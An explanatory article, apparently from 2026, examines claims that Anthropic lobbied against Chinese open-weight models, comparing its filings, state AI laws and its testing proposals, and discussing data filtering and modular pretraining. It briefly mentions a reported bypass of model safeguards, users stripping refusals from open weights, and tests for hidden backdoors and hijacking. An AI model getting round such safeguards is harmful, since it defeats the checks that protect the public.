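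Neither text would stop an ordinary American business from using a Chinese model. As Zhou notes, they could still discourage companies that have or want government customers, since maintaining one version of a product for the Pentagon and another for everyone else is expensive. Nothing links Anthropic to either text. Many members of Congress would want Chinese software out of military systems even if no American AI company had asked for its removal.

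### What the lobbying disclosures show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which institutions they contacted. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million from January to March. It spent $1.97 million from April to June, according to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC. That is more in six months than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, a figure reported in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

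| Company | January to March 2026, $ million | April to June 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Anthropic had reasons other than Chinese open-weight models for the striking growth in its lobbying spending. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) connects the first quarter's spending with the company's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. In June, export controls made Anthropic switch off Fable and Mythos, and it scrambled to negotiate with the administration. Meta and Google, which supported the July letter, each outspent Anthropic in both quarters.

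Anthropic's two lobbying filings for the first half of 2026 list distillation as a subject, but not open weights. In the first quarter, the company listed "Export Controls and Distillation" and named distillation again under the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chip exports. The second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (Anthropic, 2026) kept these entries and added a separate one for distillation. It also listed the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, another bill on export controls. These entries match two of the three measures in Amodei's July post.

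Anthropic's first-quarter filing reported contacts with Congress and the White House. Its second-quarter filing added the Commerce Department, which controls the Entity List, and the Treasury, which controls financial sanctions. The change could interest critics, but Anthropic had an urgent reason to talk to the Commerce Department about its own models, because the department had imposed the export controls on the company in June. The filing does not explain the contact with the Treasury.

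These disclosures cannot show what Anthropic asked for. A company has to name the subjects it lobbied on but not its position on them, so supporters and opponents of the same bill can file identical entries. It does not have to report meeting dates, the officials present or the text of any proposal. Some entries, such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", are broad enough to cover a request either to ban open-weight models or to leave them alone.

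Lobbying disclosure forms don't capture every conversation with officials. The law generally counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. Anthropic named seven lobbyists in the second quarter, and Amodei was not among them. A chief executive can call a cabinet secretary without his name appearing on the form. Anthropic's allies file separate reports if they are required to file.

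The absence of the words "open weights" is therefore only slight evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company listed more than 20 subjects and bills in the second quarter, some of them quite specific, and might have mentioned open models if it had run a sustained campaign against them. But both filings cover a period that ended on 30 June, more than two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. They can be evidence about the claim that laboratories brought the administration ideas for a ban every few months, but not about what anyone said in July.

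The July dispute falls in the third quarter, when the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found a spike in the big AI companies' lobbying (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). The industry was facing criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta was again the largest spender among the big technology companies, at $5.9 million. A rise in spending by companies on every side would be expected with framework drafts, threatened sanctions and new bills all under discussion at once.

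### Warnings, penalties and bans

The reports and Amodei's denial conflict less than the argument on X suggested. Anthropic could have told officials that Chinese open-weight models were dangerous and urged them to punish Moonshot for distillation without ever asking anyone to prohibit open weights. Both actions would be consistent with its public conduct, since it had written to senators accusing Alibaba of distilling Claude, and Amodei wanted "policy interventions" to deter the practice. An official who heard the warning and the call for punishment might reasonably have described Anthropic as pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, which is the claim attributed to the Times.

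The difference matters less to a business that uses Kimi K3. Just Security argues that Anthropic seems to want to target Chinese models but not open models in general. On this reading, American authorities would use unproven accusations of distillation to ban Chinese models, but leave alone open models from companies such as Mistral, Nvidia and Google. The ban would remove Anthropic's most serious open competitors without any rule against open weights. Moonshot denies the distillation accusation.

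That goes beyond what Amodei wrote, but he left room for penalties that might have this result. Sanctions punishing Moonshot for using distillation to build Kimi K3 could also keep large American hosts from offering the model. If Anthropic supported such sanctions, its critics could fairly complain that it had helped remove a competitor.

If Anthropic privately asked for a ban on American cloud companies working with Chinese developers, or for supply-chain rules against hosting their models, that would be much harder to reconcile with the July post, because Amodei told the public he did not consider such restrictions useful. The Times' sources reportedly described the cloud ban as one of the government's options. The open question in the lobbying charge is whether Anthropic wanted that ban or only penalties for distillation.

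## How the laws Anthropic backed treat open-weight models

The bills Anthropic publicly supported are available to read, though what it told officials in private is uncertain. The state laws it helped pass in 2025 and 2026 mostly require large developers to disclose how they manage risks, and a developer that complies can still publish its weights. Two other texts could have stopped a release: SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Anthropic supported only hesitantly, and the federal framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Neither bans open weights, but some of their requirements are harder to meet for a developer that publishes its weights.

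### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes, such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million of damage. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft also covered any model with similar performance, however little computing power its developer had used. That draft could have applied to a start-up simply because training had become cheaper.

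Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut it down promptly. Because a developer cannot recall published weights, a strict version of this requirement would have prohibited publishing them. Business opponents called the requirement a "kill switch" and complained that the bill favoured closed models.

Wiener fixed this problem in the final text, where a full shutdown covers only training and the copies "controlled by a developer". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the duty does not extend to open-weight copies in other people's hands. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported that Wiener said he had made significant changes for the open-source community. The bill also reserved one of nine seats on a new oversight board for a member of that community.

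Liability was harder to fix. A developer had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes caused by its model or by modified versions of it, including versions outside its control. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer stayed responsible for a version that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. If the fine-tuning exceeded both that sum and a threshold in computing power, the person who did it became responsible. A company that published weights might therefore be sued over a version it had never seen. The same rule applied to closed models, but their developers can decide who fine-tunes them and watch what happens.

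The bill limited this exposure. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that was reasonably available elsewhere, or if the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled it. Developers could be fined only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the fine for a first violation could not exceed 10% of the cost of the training computation. For a $200 million training run, the maximum would be $20 million, plus any damages.

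The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model, or a modified version, would cause or enable a catastrophe. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to enforce this. Because tests had to account for later modifications, the developer of a dangerous open-weight model would have had to address the possibility that users would remove its safeguards. SB 1047 could therefore have stopped such a release, although it never mentioned open weights as a reason to do so.

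### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

In a letter to a California Assembly committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic opposed the bill as it then stood but offered to support it if lawmakers amended it. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. It wanted developers to write and publish their own safety plans, and to share liability for a catastrophe if a plan that fell short of best practice had contributed to it. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a developer had no plan, failed to carry it out or made false statements, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

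This was much milder than the mandatory safety tests Amodei had asked the US Senate for a year earlier, and it is another exception to the consistent support for testing that he claimed in July 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the form of the risks was too unclear to write good rules, and that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047.

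Anthropic's letter did not mention open weights, but two of its requests would have affected them. One was that developers share liability even when someone else helped cause the catastrophe. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop, whereas an AI developer can in principle train a model to resist misuse. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because users can train the resistance away.

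Anthropic's other request was that a fine-tuned model count as a new one only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $500 million, the threshold would be $50 million, so a company that spent $30 million adapting it would have no duties of its own. That is good for businesses that build on open models, but the original developer would presumably stay responsible for the result, which makes publishing the weights riskier.

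Lawmakers adopted many of Anthropic's amendments and rejected many others. In Anthropic's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom of 21 August 2024, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He thought the thresholds would largely exempt smaller companies. He still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". Anthropic thus wanted to weaken the power that could have stopped an open-weight release, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it saw the bill as a way to restrict open models.

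Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention open weights. If lawmakers had acted on his objection, they might have removed the exemption that protected small open-model developers.

### The disclosure laws

Anthropic next asked only for disclosure, in its July 2025 proposal with the $100 million revenue threshold. That September, the company endorsed SB 53, another bill by Wiener (Ticong, 2025, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month.

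The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the training-cost test. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and companies under common control have combined annual revenue above $500 million. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the law's definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify the model.

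The law places no separate requirements on open-weight developers, and the wording of one provision helps them. Large developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, so publishing weights does not conflict with the duty to secure them. The law also contains no shutdown requirement. A July 2025 draft would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law omits even that disclosure.

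SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release, but it requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. A company that released the weights of a dangerous model after promising in its framework never to do so could be fined up to $1 million. However, the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the change and a justification.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the committee's later analysis. The final threshold is five times the one Anthropic had suggested.

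On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's RAISE Act that closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Under the text she had signed in December 2025, a "frontier model" could also be a smaller model that a developer had distilled from a larger one at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. That could have covered many fairly cheap open-weight models, though only from developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The amended version identifies large developers by the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

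Hochul's agreement with lawmakers also addressed incident reporting by open-weight developers, who could otherwise have had to account for events on computers they had no access to. If an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows about the incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the provision.

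Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires third-party audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The largest developers must also publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if severe harm is imminent, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, which notes that OpenAI also supported the bill. An audit costs a company money and may embarrass it, but it is not a condition for releasing a model.

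### The proposal for an aviation-style regulator

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted the government to model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies that aircraft are safe. Frontier models would be tested and audited, and if they did not meet high standards, he wrote, "their release should be blocked or reversed". Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

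Anthropic published the details the same day in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. It applies only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results and regularly let an independent evaluator check them.

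The framework offers lawmakers options for giving an agency the power to "block or deter" unsafe models. The agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe in a model as deployed. It could fine the developer or bar it from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could order the developer to restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic also suggested safeguards against abuse, such as making the agency go to court first.

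This is the nearest thing to licensing in Anthropic's public record, but it is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, whereas Anthropic's framework would let a developer in good standing release a model without approval. A developer would need the agency's consent only after a violation, to release its next model. The only licences mentioned in the framework are for evaluators.

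Anthropic proposes no separate rule for open weights, but an order to restrict access would work only on closed models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the agency could punish the developer but could not "reverse" the release. For its power to be effective on open models, the government would have to examine them beforehand. In his July post, Amodei asks for such testing "before release".

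Several commenters on one forum saw the framework's duty to protect model weights as a way to make it hard for open releases to comply, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). The text doesn't require that reading, since Anthropic writes about theft, insiders and "unauthorized" copying, and a company that publishes its own model has authorised the copying. But SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, rules that reading out by limiting the duty to "unreleased" weights, and Anthropic left that word out of its framework.

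### The Massachusetts bill

In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported rules that included much of this programme but not the power to block. State senators had put rules for frontier developers into an economic development bill, S 3178. According to Axios, Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions.

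Two days later Senator Rush offered an amendment with even more frequent checks. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, have outsiders evaluate its models at least every 120 days, and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Parts of the amendment closely follow Anthropic's framework. For instance, both have evaluators review the "appropriateness and materiality" of the redactions in a developer's risk report. Either Anthropic helped draft the amendment or somebody copied from its published proposal.

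By September Anthropic was backing the four-monthly evaluations, which Google and OpenAI opposed, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information. OpenAI had written to the negotiators in August to say that Massachusetts should copy Illinois instead. A conference committee of the two chambers had not yet decided whether to keep the language.

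The amendment gives no one the power to stop a release, and it treats open and closed models alike. Repeated evaluation is less useful for open-weight models, however, because the developer would be paying for regular inspections of a model it could no longer change. The inspections might still reveal a danger that earlier tests had missed, which would allow the public to be warned.

### One model, two developers

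Suppose an American start-up and a large American company each publish the weights of an equally capable model. Each model took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million to train. The start-up has revenue of $40 million and spends $300 million a year on AI research. The large company has revenue of $50 billion, most of it from AI.

| | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
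| Start-up | A frontier developer, but not a large one. It publishes a short report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions, reports serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. The law's civil penalties do not apply to it. | Not covered, because its revenue and its research spending are both too low |
| Large company | Does all of this, and also publishes and follows a safety framework, summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, and reports to the state on risks from internal use. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. | Tests for the four dangers, publishes the results, submits to independent evaluation, and could face a block on later releases |

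Under SB 53, neither company needs permission to publish a model. Under Anthropic's framework, the start-up could release a model, while its larger rival might get into serious trouble for releasing an equally dangerous one. SB 1047 would have covered both companies because its test was the cost of training, regardless of revenue. Replacing that test with a revenue threshold helped open-model start-ups more than any clause about open weights did.

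A business that downloads either model and fine-tunes it with little computing power would not become a frontier developer in California, because it would have to use the required amount of computing power itself to qualify.

The start-up would lose its exemption under Anthropic's framework, whatever its revenue, if investors gave it enough money to spend more than $1 billion a year on research. A small laboratory inside a large group may not be exempt under SB 53 either, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, could not count as small merely because it gives its models away.

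### How far the thresholds answer the critics

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that its thresholds were arbitrary and could shift, so start-ups would eventually fall under rules that only large companies could afford. Supporters could reply that a state agency could change the computing-power threshold from 2027, but could adjust the $100 million minimum only for inflation. The later revenue thresholds are a better reply because they exempt most start-ups, universities and hobbyists from the expensive duties, whether their models are open or closed.

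But these thresholds protect small developers, whether or not they publish weights. Meta, Nvidia and Google all publish weights, and each has far more than $500 million in revenue. Many start-ups build on models that a large company has paid to train. If a rule made Meta or Nvidia stop publishing, exempting those start-ups would not replace the models they had lost. A disclosure law is unlikely to make such large companies stop, since they can easily afford to write reports, but a power to block releases might.

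Rules that differ between states also cause problems for open models. A closed provider could in principle refuse customers in a state whose rules it disliked, but people in any state can download published weights. The strictest state could therefore set the terms for an open release across the country. A single federal standard would spare open-weight developers this problem, but Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wants state rules to stay in place unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

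The thresholds may not last. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require further legislation. Anthropic's framework similarly suggests replacing the computing-power threshold with one based on capabilities as dangerous models become cheaper to train. That change would treat equally dangerous models more consistently, and it would cover small open-weight developers that are exempt today.

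### Which texts could stop a release

| Text | Anthropic's position | Who has the main duties | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Thought its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Yes, through a court |
| Transparency proposal (July 2025) | Its own | Largest developers, for example above $100 million in revenue | No |
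| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Supported | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
| SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | None among its main provisions |
| Massachusetts amendment (2026) | Supported the four-monthly evaluations | Large frontier developers | No |
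| Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) | Its own | Above 10^25 operations, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Yes, in the options it offers lawmakers |

The laws Anthropic helped pass therefore give little support to the accusation that it tried to ban open-weight models. Critics have a better case against its June 2026 proposal, which would let the government stop large companies from releasing models, open or closed.

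Seven weeks later, in the July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei proposed tests that would apply based on a model's capability, with no threshold for revenue or spending. The start-up in the example above would fall outside the June framework, but it would have to submit to these tests if its model were capable enough.

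## Whether mandatory testing would work as a ban

A mandatory safety test would ban open-weight models only if they could not pass it. Iaso called mandatory testing "functionally a ban" but did not explain why they would fail. Other writers have supplied most of the missing steps, and together these make a good argument. But the argument covers fewer models than Iaso feared, because it applies only to a model with a dangerous ability that its developer has not managed to remove from the weights.

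### How a test becomes a prohibition

A company that publishes weights cannot back up the model's trained refusals with filters on its own servers, and other people can remove the refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, removing them is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones. Many users have neither the skill nor a reason to try, so the worry is about a small number of highly motivated people.

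To find out how much harm an open-weight model could do, a tester therefore has to examine it as such a person would use it, without safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about worst-case assessments of these models. The test then measures only the model's underlying ability, not its tendency to refuse. Since abilities grow with each generation, an open-weight model will eventually exceed any fixed limit. If the law forbids a developer to release a model that fails, it bans that model's open release without mentioning open weights.

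Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a few AI safety groups have proposed rules that happen to be incompatible with open weights, and that they describe the result as collateral damage. He thinks people can support such rules if the rules are otherwise good, but should admit the damage. Amodei's July post has no such admission.

Mandatory testing would not necessarily work as a ban. Testers might leave the safeguards on, a developer might find a way to remove the dangerous ability itself, or the authorities might respond to a failed test with something milder than a ban.

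The effect also depends on whether the limit is fixed or moves with the frontier. Open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones by the British estimate, so they would reach a fixed limit a few months after the closed models did. If the rule covered only the best models of the day, a developer that stayed slightly behind would never face the test, even if its model was more dangerous than those that had alarmed officials a year earlier. Amodei writes on Anthropic's website that he wants tests for "all sufficiently capable models", which suggests a fixed limit, but he also praises proposals aimed at "the most capable models", which suggests a moving one.

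### Two equally dangerous models

Suppose a law requires a hacking test with 100 tasks, and a model fails if testers can get it to complete more than 20. Suppose also that a closed model and an open-weight model have the same underlying ability. The numbers here are invented.

| What the testers examine | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model, with every safeguard off | 70 tasks: fails | 70 tasks: fails |
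| The model as supplied, with ordinary requests | 5 tasks: passes | 10 tasks: passes |
| The model as deployed, with testers acting as determined attackers | 15 tasks: passes | 70 tasks: fails |

The bare test stops both developers. A closed-model company would have little reason to ask for it, because it would keep the company's own best products off the market. The second test lets both models through, but gives little information about what a criminal could do with the open one. A regulator worried about misuse would probably choose the third test, which only the closed model passes.

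The two developers would also have different options after failing the test. If poor filters had let the closed developer's model complete 30 tasks, the developer could improve the filters, restrict the model to customers it had checked, and submit the same weights again. It could also pull the model if a problem appeared later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's order in that case cited an alleged way to bypass the models' safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). A closed developer's safeguards also need to be checked.

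Filters on a server would not improve the open developer's test score. The developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the weights, probably by retraining the model, or keep the weights private and sell access as a closed developer. The critics are therefore right to call this a "ban" for this model, since the law would allow the developer to offer it in any way except with open weights.

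However, the two models get different results in the example because an attacker gets help with 15 tasks from the closed model and 70 from the open one. A rule that limits danger will treat two models differently if one is more dangerous in the wrong hands. Someone who accepts the measurements but objects to the rule has to argue that the benefits of open release outweigh the extra danger.

### Amodei's reply and its gaps

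Amodei answers that the same rule would apply to closed models, that less capable models would be exempt, and that testing should settle whether open models are riskier. Of these points, the exemption would help open developers most, because it would exempt the great majority of open models in use, including the small one Iaso runs for chores.

The promise of equal treatment offers less assurance, because the same rule can produce opposite results for two developers. Anthropic's June 2026 framework points towards the third test in the table. It never mentions open-weight models, but its list of violations includes a finding that a developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Counting safeguards favours developers who can keep them in place.

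Anthropic also wanted the agency to hold all covered models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". An open developer could cite this clause in court to argue that its model should not fail if an equally capable closed one passes. The agency could answer that both models had faced the same standard. Anthropic's text does not settle which argument would be right.

Amodei's third point is partly correct. Tests can measure how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards, which is better than guessing. But they can't determine how much danger is acceptable, or whether removing the safeguards should count. In the example, the choice among the three tests determined the open model's result before anyone ran a test.

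In his July post, Amodei does not give a pass mark, name a judge or say what happens if a model fails. In his June essay, he had suggested that the judge be either a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, but he gave no pass mark there either. On 22 July Axios reported that there were no detailed safety standards even for American models, and that the administration was still working them out. Without a pass mark, nobody could have known that month whether a model like Kimi K3 would pass.

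#### The leaked bill of October 2026

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described it critically in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). Outside evaluators would assess developers but could certify themselves as qualified. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public.

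Safety advocates criticized the draft, saying it would make dangerous models too hard to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a model on the market. Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself after suffering from unpredictable government orders. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the passage on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

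The draft is evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted testing to get rid of open models. A company with that aim would want an agency that could refuse permission easily, but Anthropic proposed a procedure that would make refusal slow and difficult, which would protect an open developer as well as Anthropic. The self-interest Hashim describes is real, but the open developer shares it here.

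The department could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model, which would still be awkward for open developers. They would have no official target to meet before publishing a model's weights, and they could not take the weights back if they guessed wrong.

### Whether an open-weight model could be built to pass

The argument that testing amounts to a ban would fail if developers could remove a dangerous ability from the weights and keep the rest. Researchers made some progress on this in 2025 and 2026.

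#### Filtering the training data

The simplest method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2025 with text about biological hazards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it the missing abilities as models given safeguards after the main training. Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers published work that used filtering to remove harmful information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

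Researchers do not yet know which kinds of abilities filtering can keep out of a model, or how to filter developers' enormous datasets well. A model can also gain abilities that nobody could trace to particular documents. Filtering does not stop a user from giving the model the missing documents to read, although the user would have to find them first.

Filtering the training data also has a commercial drawback. Vaccine researchers need much of the virology that a filter would remove, so a developer that wanted to serve both the public and approved laboratories would have to train two models.

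#### Training in removable modules

The modular research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei cited in July is meant to avoid this drawback. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a network with a large core and a small module for each sensitive field. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only some of the time. When the text is general, the core always learns from it, and the researchers occasionally switch on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can delete a module to remove most of what the model learned about that field.

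The main experiment used a modular model with 800 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They compared it with five separately trained models, each with different material filtered out. The modular model nearly matched them in what it kept and what it lost, using a fifth of the training compute.

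The researchers then tried to teach each model the missing material, using a small fixed sample. The modular model resisted learning it about as well as the filtered models did, and much better than a model they had trained normally and then tried to make forget the material.

They scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model matched its ability to predict text in a given field. A fully trained ordinary model scores 1, and a lower score in a forbidden field means better removal. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data by field, the modular model scored 0.60 in the forbidden fields and the filtered models scored 0.85. This advantage is important because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly, but the modular model's removal was still far from complete.

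Roland and colleagues got better results with larger models, as the gap between what the models kept and what they lost widened from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers think a small model's score in a forbidden field mostly reflects general knowledge of language, which no filter would remove.

Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. The researchers say they have not checked whether the trend continues at that scale, or whether the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant would undo the separation. They also measured how well models predicted text, whereas a regulator would want to know what a model could do. Their attempts to restore the missing knowledge simulated an attacker with limited means. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of it, even from a filtered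 model.

#### What this means for a test

In the invented example, if filtering or modules cut the open model's score from 70 tasks to 15, that model would pass all three tests, while the closed model would still fail the first. An open developer would then have a way to comply, so testing would not be a ban in the critics' sense. How realistic such a reduction is depends on the danger.

Biology looks the most promising, because much of the specialised knowledge is in a literature that a developer can identify and set apart. O'Brien and colleagues got their result there. Hacking is harder, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. Their experiment used research papers as the cybersecurity material and left general code in the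 core. Removing programming from a model like Kimi K3 would remove much of the reason to use it.

Amodei also wants tests for alignment. Neither method addresses that problem, and there is no obvious module to delete.

But a model near the frontier in general ability might pass a hacking test without any of these methods if it were weak enough at hacking. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reads work by Britain's AI Security Institute as showing that a model's closeness to the frontier in dangerous abilities matters more than whether its weights are open. The institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, despite its high general score. If the limit had been set at those models' level, Kimi K3 could have passed in July 2026 even with its safeguards off, though its successors might not.

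According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open-weight models, safeguards designed for open release are still at an early stage, and developers may not use them without stronger incentives. A testing law could provide that incentive if it gave developers credit for making their models resistant to tampering. Amodei could have made this argument in July, but he mentioned the modular research only in passing. It would have been a better reply to the charge that mandatory testing would work as a ban than the promise of equal treatment.

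### The cost of complying

The expense of testing could also drive out open developers, even if their models were safe. Masnick worries about this in Techdirt, warning that the paperwork could leave only a few providers. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers, who thought Amodei's position defensible in principle, also noted that a rich frontier laboratory can absorb the burden more easily than a small open-source team.

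The usual answer is to exempt smaller or less capable developers, as the state laws Anthropic supported do. This works well for hobbyists, universities and most start-ups. A company that has trained a model near the frontier has usually spent so much on computing power that the cost of a test should not determine whether it can compete.

A closed developer controls every version of its model, but thousands of people may alter an open one after its release. If each altered version of a capable model needed its own test, few of these people could afford to continue. Amodei's July post does not say whether each version would need one.

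Governments could also lower the cost by doing the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposal for a federal testing requirement, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. An author at Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models, but says the centre lacks the money even for its current duties.

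Understaffing at CAISI could help or hurt an open developer, depending on how the law is written. The Institute for Security and Technology expects a testing requirement to have real force only once CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. That is true if developers may release a model when the agency hasn't finished testing it. If they have to wait for an answer, understaffing delays the release. Sacks's joke about a "DMV for AI" applies to the second kind of law.

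### Reaching developers in China

Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective. Without China's cooperation, an American rule could stop Meta or Nvidia from publishing a model but not Moonshot. Masnick similarly says that vetting technologies in advance often hands the market to foreign competitors. A domestic rule would also do little for Anthropic's sales, because its strongest open competitors would carry on as before.

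American and British officials can test a Chinese model after its release, as they did with Kimi K3, and publish the results within days, but they cannot recall the weights. The Just Security article therefore proposes directing testing standards at the American companies that host Chinese models or build products on them. Large customers would ask for the standards first, then government buyers would, and test results could eventually justify legal restrictions on hosting.

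The article's list of things to test is much broader than Amodei's. It includes how easily outsiders can trick or hijack a model, whether the model has hidden backdoors, and its "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The author thinks a model of any size or nationality should count as safe if it meets the standards, but adds that on present evidence "no Chinese model would come close".

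A test like this would work much like a ban on Chinese models. It would have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks, since a model could fail for repeating the Chinese government's account of history. Amodei did not propose such a test, but in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already telling reporters that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. When a company asks for mandatory testing without saying what the tests should contain, it leaves that decision to others.

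### The testing schemes of 2026

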